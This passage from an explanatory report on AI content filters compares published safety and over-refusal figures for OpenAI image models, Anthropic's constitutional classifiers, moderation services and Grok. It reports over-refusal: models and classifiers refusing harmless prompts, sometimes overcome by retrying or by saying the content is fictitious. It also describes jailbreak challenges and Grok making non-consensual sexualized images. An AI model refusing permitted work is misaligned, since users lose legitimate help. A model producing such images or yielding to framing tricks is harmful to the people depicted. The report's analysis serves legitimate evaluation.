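If the two checks' errors had been independent, about 20 forbidden pictures would have got past both in standard mode and about 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58, so the errors overlapped only a little more than they would have by chance, perhaps because one check examined the words and the other the picture. The errors of two classifiers that both examined the words might have overlapped much more.

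Thinking mode had a much lower combined recall than standard mode, but the share of final results that were forbidden pictures was almost the same. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the checks had fewer forbidden pictures to catch. Those it still made may also have been subtler. Recall alone therefore greatly understates how safe thinking mode was.

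Measured recall also depends on the model that judged the pictures. OpenAI ran it with a high level of reasoning and used the consensus of ten judgements for each picture. If both this model and the picture check missed a forbidden picture, OpenAI would not have counted it among the 685, and the true recall would be lower than 96.1%.

When either check can stop a request, wrongful blocks also add up. A cascade blocks a request only when both stages flag it, so it wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests. The table compares the two rules for checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

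| Rule, with independent errors | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 1% | 3.96% |
| Both checks must flag | 19% | 0.04% |

The 19% is why a cascade's first stage needs a low threshold.

### ChatGPT Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI compared Sunburst and Flare, the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, with version 2.0. All the prompts were again attempts to produce forbidden pictures. This table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture the user would have seen.

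| Subject | Sunburst | Flare | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Political content | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
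| All subjects, including others | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The newer models had lower rates overall, but none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, either overall or for any single subject. Some of the percentages must be based on very small counts. The extremism figures fit a test of 39 prompts in which version 2.0 showed one unsafe picture and the newer models showed none. By the rule of thumb above, no failures in 39 tests would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 8%. The figures for sexual content fit a drop from four unsafe pictures to one among 193 prompts.

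Overall, both new models produced safe pictures significantly more often than version 2.0, and the system blocked significantly fewer of their requests. It blocked 21.9% of requests to Sunburst, compared with 23.1% for version 2.0. The safeguards also worked differently by subject. Sunburst turned 87.7% of the prompts about hate into safe pictures, but only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the system blocked almost all the other sexual prompts.

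The system blocked 21.9% of Sunburst's prompts and showed unsafe pictures for 1.09%. If every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe picture, the system's recall, or the share of unsafe pictures it caught, would be about 95%. The true recall could be lower, because OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whenever the safeguards stopped it and the user saw no picture. Some of those prompts might have produced a harmless picture, as many of the prompts it let through did.

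OpenAI did not report how often version 2.5 blocked permitted requests. Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so a system that refused all requests would have scored a perfect 0% for unsafe pictures shown. OpenAI's 2025 test of 4o image generation included permitted requests, so readers could compare safety with wrongful refusals for that release, which they cannot do for version 2.5.

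Results from different tests are not comparable either. In standard mode, version 2.0 let through 0.9% in OpenAI's April test but 1.64% in its September test, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. For example, the 52% safe rate for Google's Nano Banana Pro in *A Safety Report* came from different prompts and a different judge.

These rates don't measure how often users receive unsafe pictures in ordinary use, which also depends on how often people make requests like the ones in the test. People create 4 billion pictures with OpenAI's products each week. If one request in 1,000 were like those in the test, an invented figure, 4 million pictures would come from such requests, and at Sunburst's rate about 44,000 of them would be unsafe. If it were one in 100,000, about 440 would be unsafe.

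### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on how much harm its text safeguards stop, how many harmless requests they refuse and how much computation they require. These safeguards cover a narrow range of subjects, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes input and output classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of what the policy allows and forbids. For example, the policy allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

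Anthropic was particularly concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many forbidden questions. To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to ten such questions. In two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computation to be practical.

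Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training failed to stop 86% of them, and adding the classifiers cut that to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

A fixed set of attacks is easier to defend against than people who learn from each failure. In February 2025 Anthropic opened the improved system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight questions. Then four participants did, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

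The public test was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although it could normally have updated them after an attack. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of the submissions. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result with a better grading method.

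The second generation, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a very small classifier first examines the internal numbers Claude calculates as it works. If it flags an exchange, a more powerful set of classifiers makes the final decision. This second stage judges the answer together with the question, because an answer can appear harmless alone. In tests by human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computation by 50%, which made the small first stage necessary. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports that the full cascade needs 40 times less computation than running the combined question-and-answer classifier on every exchange.

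| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found by human testers | 1 in about 3,700 hours | 0 in about 1,700 hours |

Out of a million harmless requests, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the second about 500. The second figure comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is better evidence about everyday use than test prompts would be. The cost estimate applies to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

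The evidence on jailbreaks is less conclusive. If testers were still finding one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would have a better than even chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Anthropic's count of individual attacks is stronger evidence. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

These low rates of wrongful refusal may be hard to match on other subjects. Few ordinary conversations involve topics close to nerve agent production, but many harmless ones involve violence, sex or self-harm.

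### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside Microsoft can assess Bing in a similar way, because Microsoft does not publish the values of the accuracy metrics it tracks. It has also never published the score from the measurement method it built for Bing Chat in 2023. This is common in the industry. Wallach told Microsoft Research that filtering is widespread but that "people are seldom very transparent about what's actually going on there".

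In its report for the first half of 2026, Microsoft argues that Bing's search and generative features generally fall outside the Digital Services Act's definition of "content moderation", so it presents its description of the classifiers as additional information.

A company might also worry that publishing recall for each kind of harm would show attackers its weakest filter, though OpenAI publishes results by subject for its image generators. Microsoft could publish an average recall and false positive rate for Bing and explain how it chose and labelled the test requests. This would be of little use to attackers and would let outsiders check whether the filters were improving.

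Regulators can demand information that companies don't publish. On 14 March 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections in June, the European Commission asked Microsoft for information about risks from Copilot in Bing and Image Creator. The Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) announced a legally binding request on 17 May for internal documents and data that Microsoft had not included in its first response. The Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the law in how it handled the risks of invented answers, the rapid spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

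Microsoft had until 27 May to reply. The Commission could fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for missing the deadline or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If Microsoft missed the deadline, it could also face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide annual turnover. The request was a step in an investigation, and the Commission had not found that Bing had broken the law. The Commission said it would assess the replies before deciding whether to go further, possibly by opening formal proceedings.

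## What do the filters block by mistake, and who is affected?

In October 2023, soon after Microsoft moved Bing Image Creator to DALL·E 3, users began receiving content warnings for harmless requests. One user asked for "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots" and another for a man breaking a server rack with a sledgehammer, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*. The warning for the second request is easier to explain, because that request involves some violence, though only against a computer.

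The "surprise me" button, which creates a random image, triggered the same warnings. The user's wording can't have been the cause, because Microsoft's software had chosen the subject. Microsoft did not say whether a text filter had stopped a prompt from its system or a check on the finished picture had flagged something DALL·E 3 drew.

The service acknowledged in its notice to users that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reported on 12 October that Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft had first called the reports weird, then wrote that the company was "improving the moderation system". By then, only some of the problems had gone.

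### Why harmless requests get blocked

Filters often block harmless requests because they contain a certain word. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a person in the video game Call of Duty and is refused because of the word "kill". Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in image generators. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused to illustrate a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft, while two other models drew it.

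Newer systems still make such mistakes. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. Safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four other creative prompts as "violative cyber content". The researchers got past some refusals in the test by trying again, and others only by stating that the content was fictitious.

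Lowering a filter's threshold can make rare errors common. One user complained that the filter "got overzealous over the weekend". IBTimes UK suspected that Microsoft was reacting to pictures users had made with the tool, including one of Mickey Mouse carrying out the 9/11 attacks. A lower threshold or a longer blocklist could account for the sudden change, but Microsoft never explained what had happened.

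The number of checks also matters, because any one of them can stop a request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, recorded which check stopped a prompt when six models received 7,664 test prompts in August 2026. With Claude Opus 5, the model itself refused 790 prompts and Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794, of which 517 came from collections of harmless prompts. The classifier would still have stopped those 517 if the model had been retrained to refuse less.

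### Tests built from suspicious but harmless requests

XSTest, from 2023, was the first test set for wrongful refusals by language models, and has 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts generated by language models, including 1,319 in its most difficult part, OR-Bench-Hard. Jordan's results show that models have improved a lot on XSTest but still have difficulty with OR-Bench. StrongREJECT, in the last column, contains harmful requests, so a high figure there is good.

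| What stopped the prompt | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, input classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

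Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts when both of its checks are counted, and the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of those failures. Models that refused few harmless prompts usually refused fewer harmful ones too, though Gemini 3 Flash was an exception.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Some studies search for stock phrases. On Jordan's full set of prompts, that method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the rate was 20.9% when two models judged the whole answer. GPT-5 mini often opened with an apology or a similar phrase and then answered anyway.

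For images, Cheng and colleagues built OVERT, a set of 4,600 harmless prompts in nine sensitive categories, with 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. This table gives the results on a sample of the harmless prompts and on the harmful set. A result counts as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|
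| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

DALL·E 3's API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so some wrongful refusals did not improve safety. The same model refused far more often in ChatGPT. The gap was especially wide for harmless prompts that touched on an individual's privacy, of which it refused 88.0% in ChatGPT and 7.5% through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. ChatGPT's own refusals may also have added to the total.

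In the illegal activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused a larger share of harmless prompts (74%) than harmful ones (67%). For example, it refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic picture of people charting such routes in a warehouse.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. *AtelierEval* (2026), by contrast, used 7,200 prompts for ordinary creative tasks. The image generators refused only 5 of them, and all 5 refusals came from Flux-Pro. A crime novelist or a sex educator could be wrongly blocked every week, even if someone who makes birthday cards may never be.

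### Words for groups of people

Microsoft acknowledges in its note on Copilot that if its system flagged prompts containing "gay" as potentially harmful, the result could be too few legitimate images and texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Microsoft presents this as a possibility and gives no figures.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues measured the effect by sending five million queries to five commercial text-moderation services during 2024. The Microsoft service they tested was Azure Content Moderator, which is older than the Azure filters described earlier. The table shows the errors on two of the four test sets, Civil Comments (fairly long reader comments) and HateXplain (short posts).

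| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, a Google unit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

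Every service wrongly flagged far more of the short posts, which give a classifier little context. The worst single result came from a third test set, where Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only half were toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority and compared the scores to isolate the effect of one word. "Gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the largest effect overall, and terms for Latino people often had none. A likely cause is the training data. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing the experiment's neutral identity terms were labelled hateful, so a classifier trained on similar data could learn that the term itself predicts hate.

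The researchers also read 928 of the texts counted as wrongly flagged. Many were plain descriptions, replies that argued against hate, or slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. The researchers judged some of these texts hateful after all, including 13% of those Perspective had flagged, so the false positive rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, asked whose stories such filters would stop an AI system from telling. Besides online comments, they tested plot summaries of films and television episodes, and treated a summary as harmless if the film or programme was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. For each of nine groups, they calculated

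suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group ÷ overall false positive rate

A value of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. All five services tested had a value well above 1 for at least one group, and the value was often 2 or 3. Texts about non-Christian religions fared badly most consistently. The reasons for flagging texts followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate.

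But the highest value, 5.05, was for OpenAI's service on plot summaries about men. Claude, which the researchers instructed to act as a moderator, wrongly flagged about 25% of the summaries about men, compared with 8% of all harmless creative texts. Texts about white people also fared worse than average on several services.

This seems to contradict Hartmann and colleagues, who found that minorities bore most of the burden, but the two studies measured different things. Swapping one word shows the effect of that word, while plot summaries also differ in the events they describe. Violence was the most common theme among wrongly flagged summaries, and films about men may contain more shootings. Results also depend on the service. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems and found that identical sentences received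 markedly different scores from different systems. Neither of the two larger studies tested the classifiers in Bing or Copilot, so their percentages can't be applied to those products.

Filters can also affect groups before a model is trained. When OpenAI's filters for sexual images removed too many pictures of women from its training data, OpenAI gave two possible causes. Public image collections may contain more sexualized pictures of women, and the filter may have learned a bias. In the second case, the filter would have discarded innocent photographs because they showed women.

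### Dialect and reclaimed words

Some people are at a disadvantage because of how they write, whatever the subject. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews earlier work in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem was how people had labelled the training examples. When researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, they called fewer tweets offensive. In another study, the accounts of some prominent drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists because the drag queens used mock insults in a friendly way.

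In a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues, which Sabadin and colleagues also discuss, four models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The models had probably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but very little of a community's own use of a slur. A general lack of English data can't explain these errors.

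### Languages other than English

Microsoft says that Copilot performed best in English at its release and that newer models have narrowed the gap with other languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, using harmful and harmless sentences that share the same words. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

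A classifier that recognizes almost no unsafe content in Arabic may also raise few false alarms there, so counting only wrongful blocks can make it appear to treat Arabic speakers well when it leaves them unprotected. Classifiers can also flag too much in some languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script by itself raises the score for unsafe content. Its developers added training examples to remove the shortcut.

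*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, chat models often answer harmful requests and continue to answer harmless ones, so the models themselves seem to err mainly by refusing too little. Their internal representations of the two kinds of request still differ, but that difference less often leads to a refusal.

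Estimates of the language gap vary. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used people's ratings of whole answers and found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Rating whole answers is easier than telling apart sentences with the same vocabulary.

The test sets also have faults. One widely used multilingual set labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, so a classifier that correctly lets it through is counted as missing a harmful request. Many sets are also machine translations from English. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the *BabelSafe* test set in each language, based on the AI rules of 13 jurisdictions, and included safe questions that mention forbidden subjects. Even so, speakers of those languages agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time.

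### What a wrongful block costs

Users lose more when a filter mistakenly blocks a request about health, sex, history or abuse than when it blocks a picture of a cat in a hat, because the vocabulary of those subjects overlaps with what the filters are built to detect. A woman describing what her husband did to her may use the same words as a man threatening his wife. A history teacher may need to quote a propaganda poster to critique it.

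In OVERT, the systems other than Stable Diffusion refused 34% to 68% of harmless prompts in the sexual content category and 9% to 35% of those related to self-harm. An ordinary search engine can make a refusal less harmful by showing links, as Bing does. If a chat assistant that can't show links refuses a teenager's question about contraception, the teenager may conclude that the question was shameful or take it to a worse source. The teenager may also miss a correct answer, like the voters whose questions Copilot declined.

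Sometimes a filter works as intended, but the policy it enforces blocks a legitimate use. OpenAI treated nudity in a medical context as a violation of its rules for DALL·E 3. If a nursing student were refused an anatomical picture under that policy, no measure of over-blocking would count the refusal, because the provider had chosen to forbid such images.

Repeated blocks may also change what people are willing to write. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or leave a platform.

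### Can providers block less without letting more through?

Providers accept some mistaken blocks when the harm would be severe, as OpenAI did when it tuned its classifier for uploaded photos to protect children. For milder harms, providers can set a higher threshold for blocking and adjust the limits by age. Copilot gives teenagers extra protection by default on some of its chat services, although Microsoft admits that what suits a teenager also depends on culture and circumstances. A stricter setting could protect a 14-year-old from sexual role-play but also block information on how to report abuse.

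Poorly chosen thresholds cause some avoidable errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that several services ranked texts by harmfulness much better than their yes-or-no decisions suggested, and they called on providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. Better training data can reduce both false positives and false negatives, as the cleaned labels did for DALL·E 3's classifier.

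Providers also hope that models that consider context will make fewer mistakes, and some evidence supports this. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio input. Gemini-2.5 refused 66.2% of the harmless requests on average, but all the models refused fewer when they also received a written description of the background. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers, which judge an answer together with the question, also wrongly refused fewer requests than the first version, though Anthropic had changed other parts of the system too.

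The case for written reasoning is weaker. Na's comparison of two guards found that it helped little on text. The reasoning monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 should be better at handling a request for a fireworks display in Minecraft, but OpenAI has published no figures on permitted requests that would show whether it is.

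## What harmful content still gets through, and why?

Safeguards can block harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a cat in a cowboy hat, and still let seriously harmful material through. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot's protections "may occasionally fail". Its examples include hate symbols in generated pictures and sexual content that gets past the filters.

Many of these failures are classifier misses, which better training examples or a lower threshold can reduce. Other harmful content would get through even if the classifier were more accurate.

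### Facts that the content does not show

A swimsuit picture that a stranger made to humiliate a woman can look just like one she asked for, so a classifier that examines only the content can't tell which is harmful. A wrong voting deadline can get through for the same reason, since it looks like a correct one.

What users say about consent may not help, because it can be false. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in January 2026, they told it that the people in their photos had not consented, but the photos showed the journalists themselves, who were all taking part in the test. Someone else could just as easily claim consent that nobody had given.

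When a filter lacks a fact it needs, the provider can use a rule that does not depend on that fact, such as a ban on sexual pictures of any real person. This also blocks people who want such pictures of themselves, which is a fairly small loss. The equivalent for false statements is to refuse a whole subject, as Gemini did with elections, which is a much larger loss.

### Harm spread over a conversation

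Suppose a teenager asks an assistant for a 200-calorie breakfast, then a lunch with hardly any fat, and then an excuse to give her parents for missing dinner. Each request could have a harmless reason, but together they suggest an eating disorder, and an assistant that simply answers each one is helping her hide it.

Copilot's input classifiers receive the conversation history but may not use it well, since a classifier trained mostly on single messages could give too much weight to the latest one. The history also covers only the current chat. OpenAI's safety summaries carry some warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, but OpenAI can't see what the same person asked on a competitor's service.

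### Harm outside the policy's categories

A classifier scores only the kinds of harm that its developers chose. None of Azure's four default categories covers alcohol, so a picture of 15-year-olds getting drunk at a party could count as safe in all of them, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

The category a filter looks for can be too narrow. A filter that looks for nudity will pass a picture of a woman in a bikini, which is right if she took the picture at the beach. But if a colleague made it with AI from her office portrait, she may feel as violated as if it had shown her naked.

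### Microsoft's image tools in early 2024

In January 2024, fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift drew more than 27 million views on X, according to the OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024). 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the pictures to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft's image tool Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities. This is good evidence that people misused Designer, but it does not prove that Designer made every picture that spread.

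Microsoft said it was investigating and that its code of conduct prohibited using its tools to make adult or non-consensual intimate content. It then added protections to Designer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the pictures "alarming and terrible". Microsoft's rules already forbade them, so if Designer made any of them, its safeguards had failed to detect them.

By then Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, was already warning the company about a different problem. Jones did not work on the image tools but had tested one of them, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that the product could "add harmful content despite a benign request". *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that, when given only the prompt "car accident", it tended to include a sexually objectified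 woman in some of the pictures. Jones also complained of violence, underage drinking, drug use, political bias and conspiracy theories, several of which fall outside the usual filter categories.

Jones had reported his findings inside Microsoft in December 2023 and asked it to withdraw the product. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL·E 3 model the tool used. According to Stuff, he heard nothing back, so he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. After he wrote to the Commission, Microsoft said it appreciated his efforts to test its technology and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. The Commission confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further.

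Two days after the letter, Microsoft was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said it was continuously monitoring and strengthening its filters. But the tool still produced violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters.

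Microsoft blocked the terms "pro choice" and "pro life", although both are harmless prompts and the image model had added demons and monsters to the pictures by itself. The blocklist kept both sides of the abortion debate from using their own names. A check on the finished picture would have stopped the demons and monsters and still let someone illustrate a campaign leaflet. Blocking "car accident" in the same way would have meant refusing many innocent requests.

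Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of these problems. That was one engineer's judgement, but it fits the later OVERT results, in which DALL·E 3 responded safely to more of the harmful prompts in ChatGPT than through the API. If Jones was right, Microsoft could have prevented many of the pictures with existing safeguards.

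### Grok's edited photographs

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported. A month earlier, changes to Grok's instructions had led to antisemitic posts. Grok could also edit photographs. Users on X could ask Grok's account to change a picture of someone else, and the account would post the result publicly.

In late December, users began flooding Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

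Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort the pictures and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics gave the third estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

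| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not given |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions, and none is a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Its definition of sexualized images would have included Musk's picture of himself. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images lacked consent, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. By comparison,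 one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 in total. Chance variation in a sample of that size would allow for roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate is therefore the middle of a range, although Vergnolle (2026) treats it as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a commentary on the case.

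### What X changed and what testers still got

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X put the responsibility on users, with a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

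X announced two sets of restrictions that month:

- On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures.
- On 14 January it said that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying users. It also said it would stop everyone from generating such pictures with Grok on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported.

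Conger and colleagues found that after restrictions were introduced, Grok's account ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

A reporter from The Verge tested Grok on photos of himself, and it edited them to remove his clothes, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. It did this for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account. Musk blamed "user requests" and occasional hacking of Grok's prompts, according to techyes.

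Nine Reuters journalists ran the most systematic retest, which Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes. They uploaded photos of fully clothed people and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person was vulnerable or would be upset.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

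The rate fell between the two rounds, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. In 17 of the first 45 cases, the journalists had told Grok that they would use the picture to degrade the person. Only seven of Grok's replies in the whole test called a request inappropriate. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

### Failed filters or permissive rules?

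The Reuters journalists sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The journalists had stated the lack of consent in the prompt, so detecting it was clearly possible in January 2026.

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, so the sexualized pictures of children were a failure to enforce its own policy. The leotard pictures may have escaped a filter meant to catch them, or X may have written its new restriction mainly with bikinis in mind.

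Harmful content seems to get through on the Grok app and website because of policy choices. X announced limits only for Grok on X, and it restricted some kinds of picture only where the law required it. Its rules for users' posts were also permissive. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the organization reported a post that advertised tools for undressing people in photos. X replied that the post did not break its policies, so a better classifier would have made no difference.

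Vergnolle argues that xAI deliberately left Grok without guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. But a team that small is also likely to make careless mistakes, so its size does not show whether xAI wanted this result or merely did little to prevent it.

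### Investigations and new laws

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and elsewhere began investigations in January. Malaysia and some other countries banned Grok, and some of the bans ended after new safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online services, gave its investigation of X "the highest priority" and was still issuing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

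The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January and had not concluded it by early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and that it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it.

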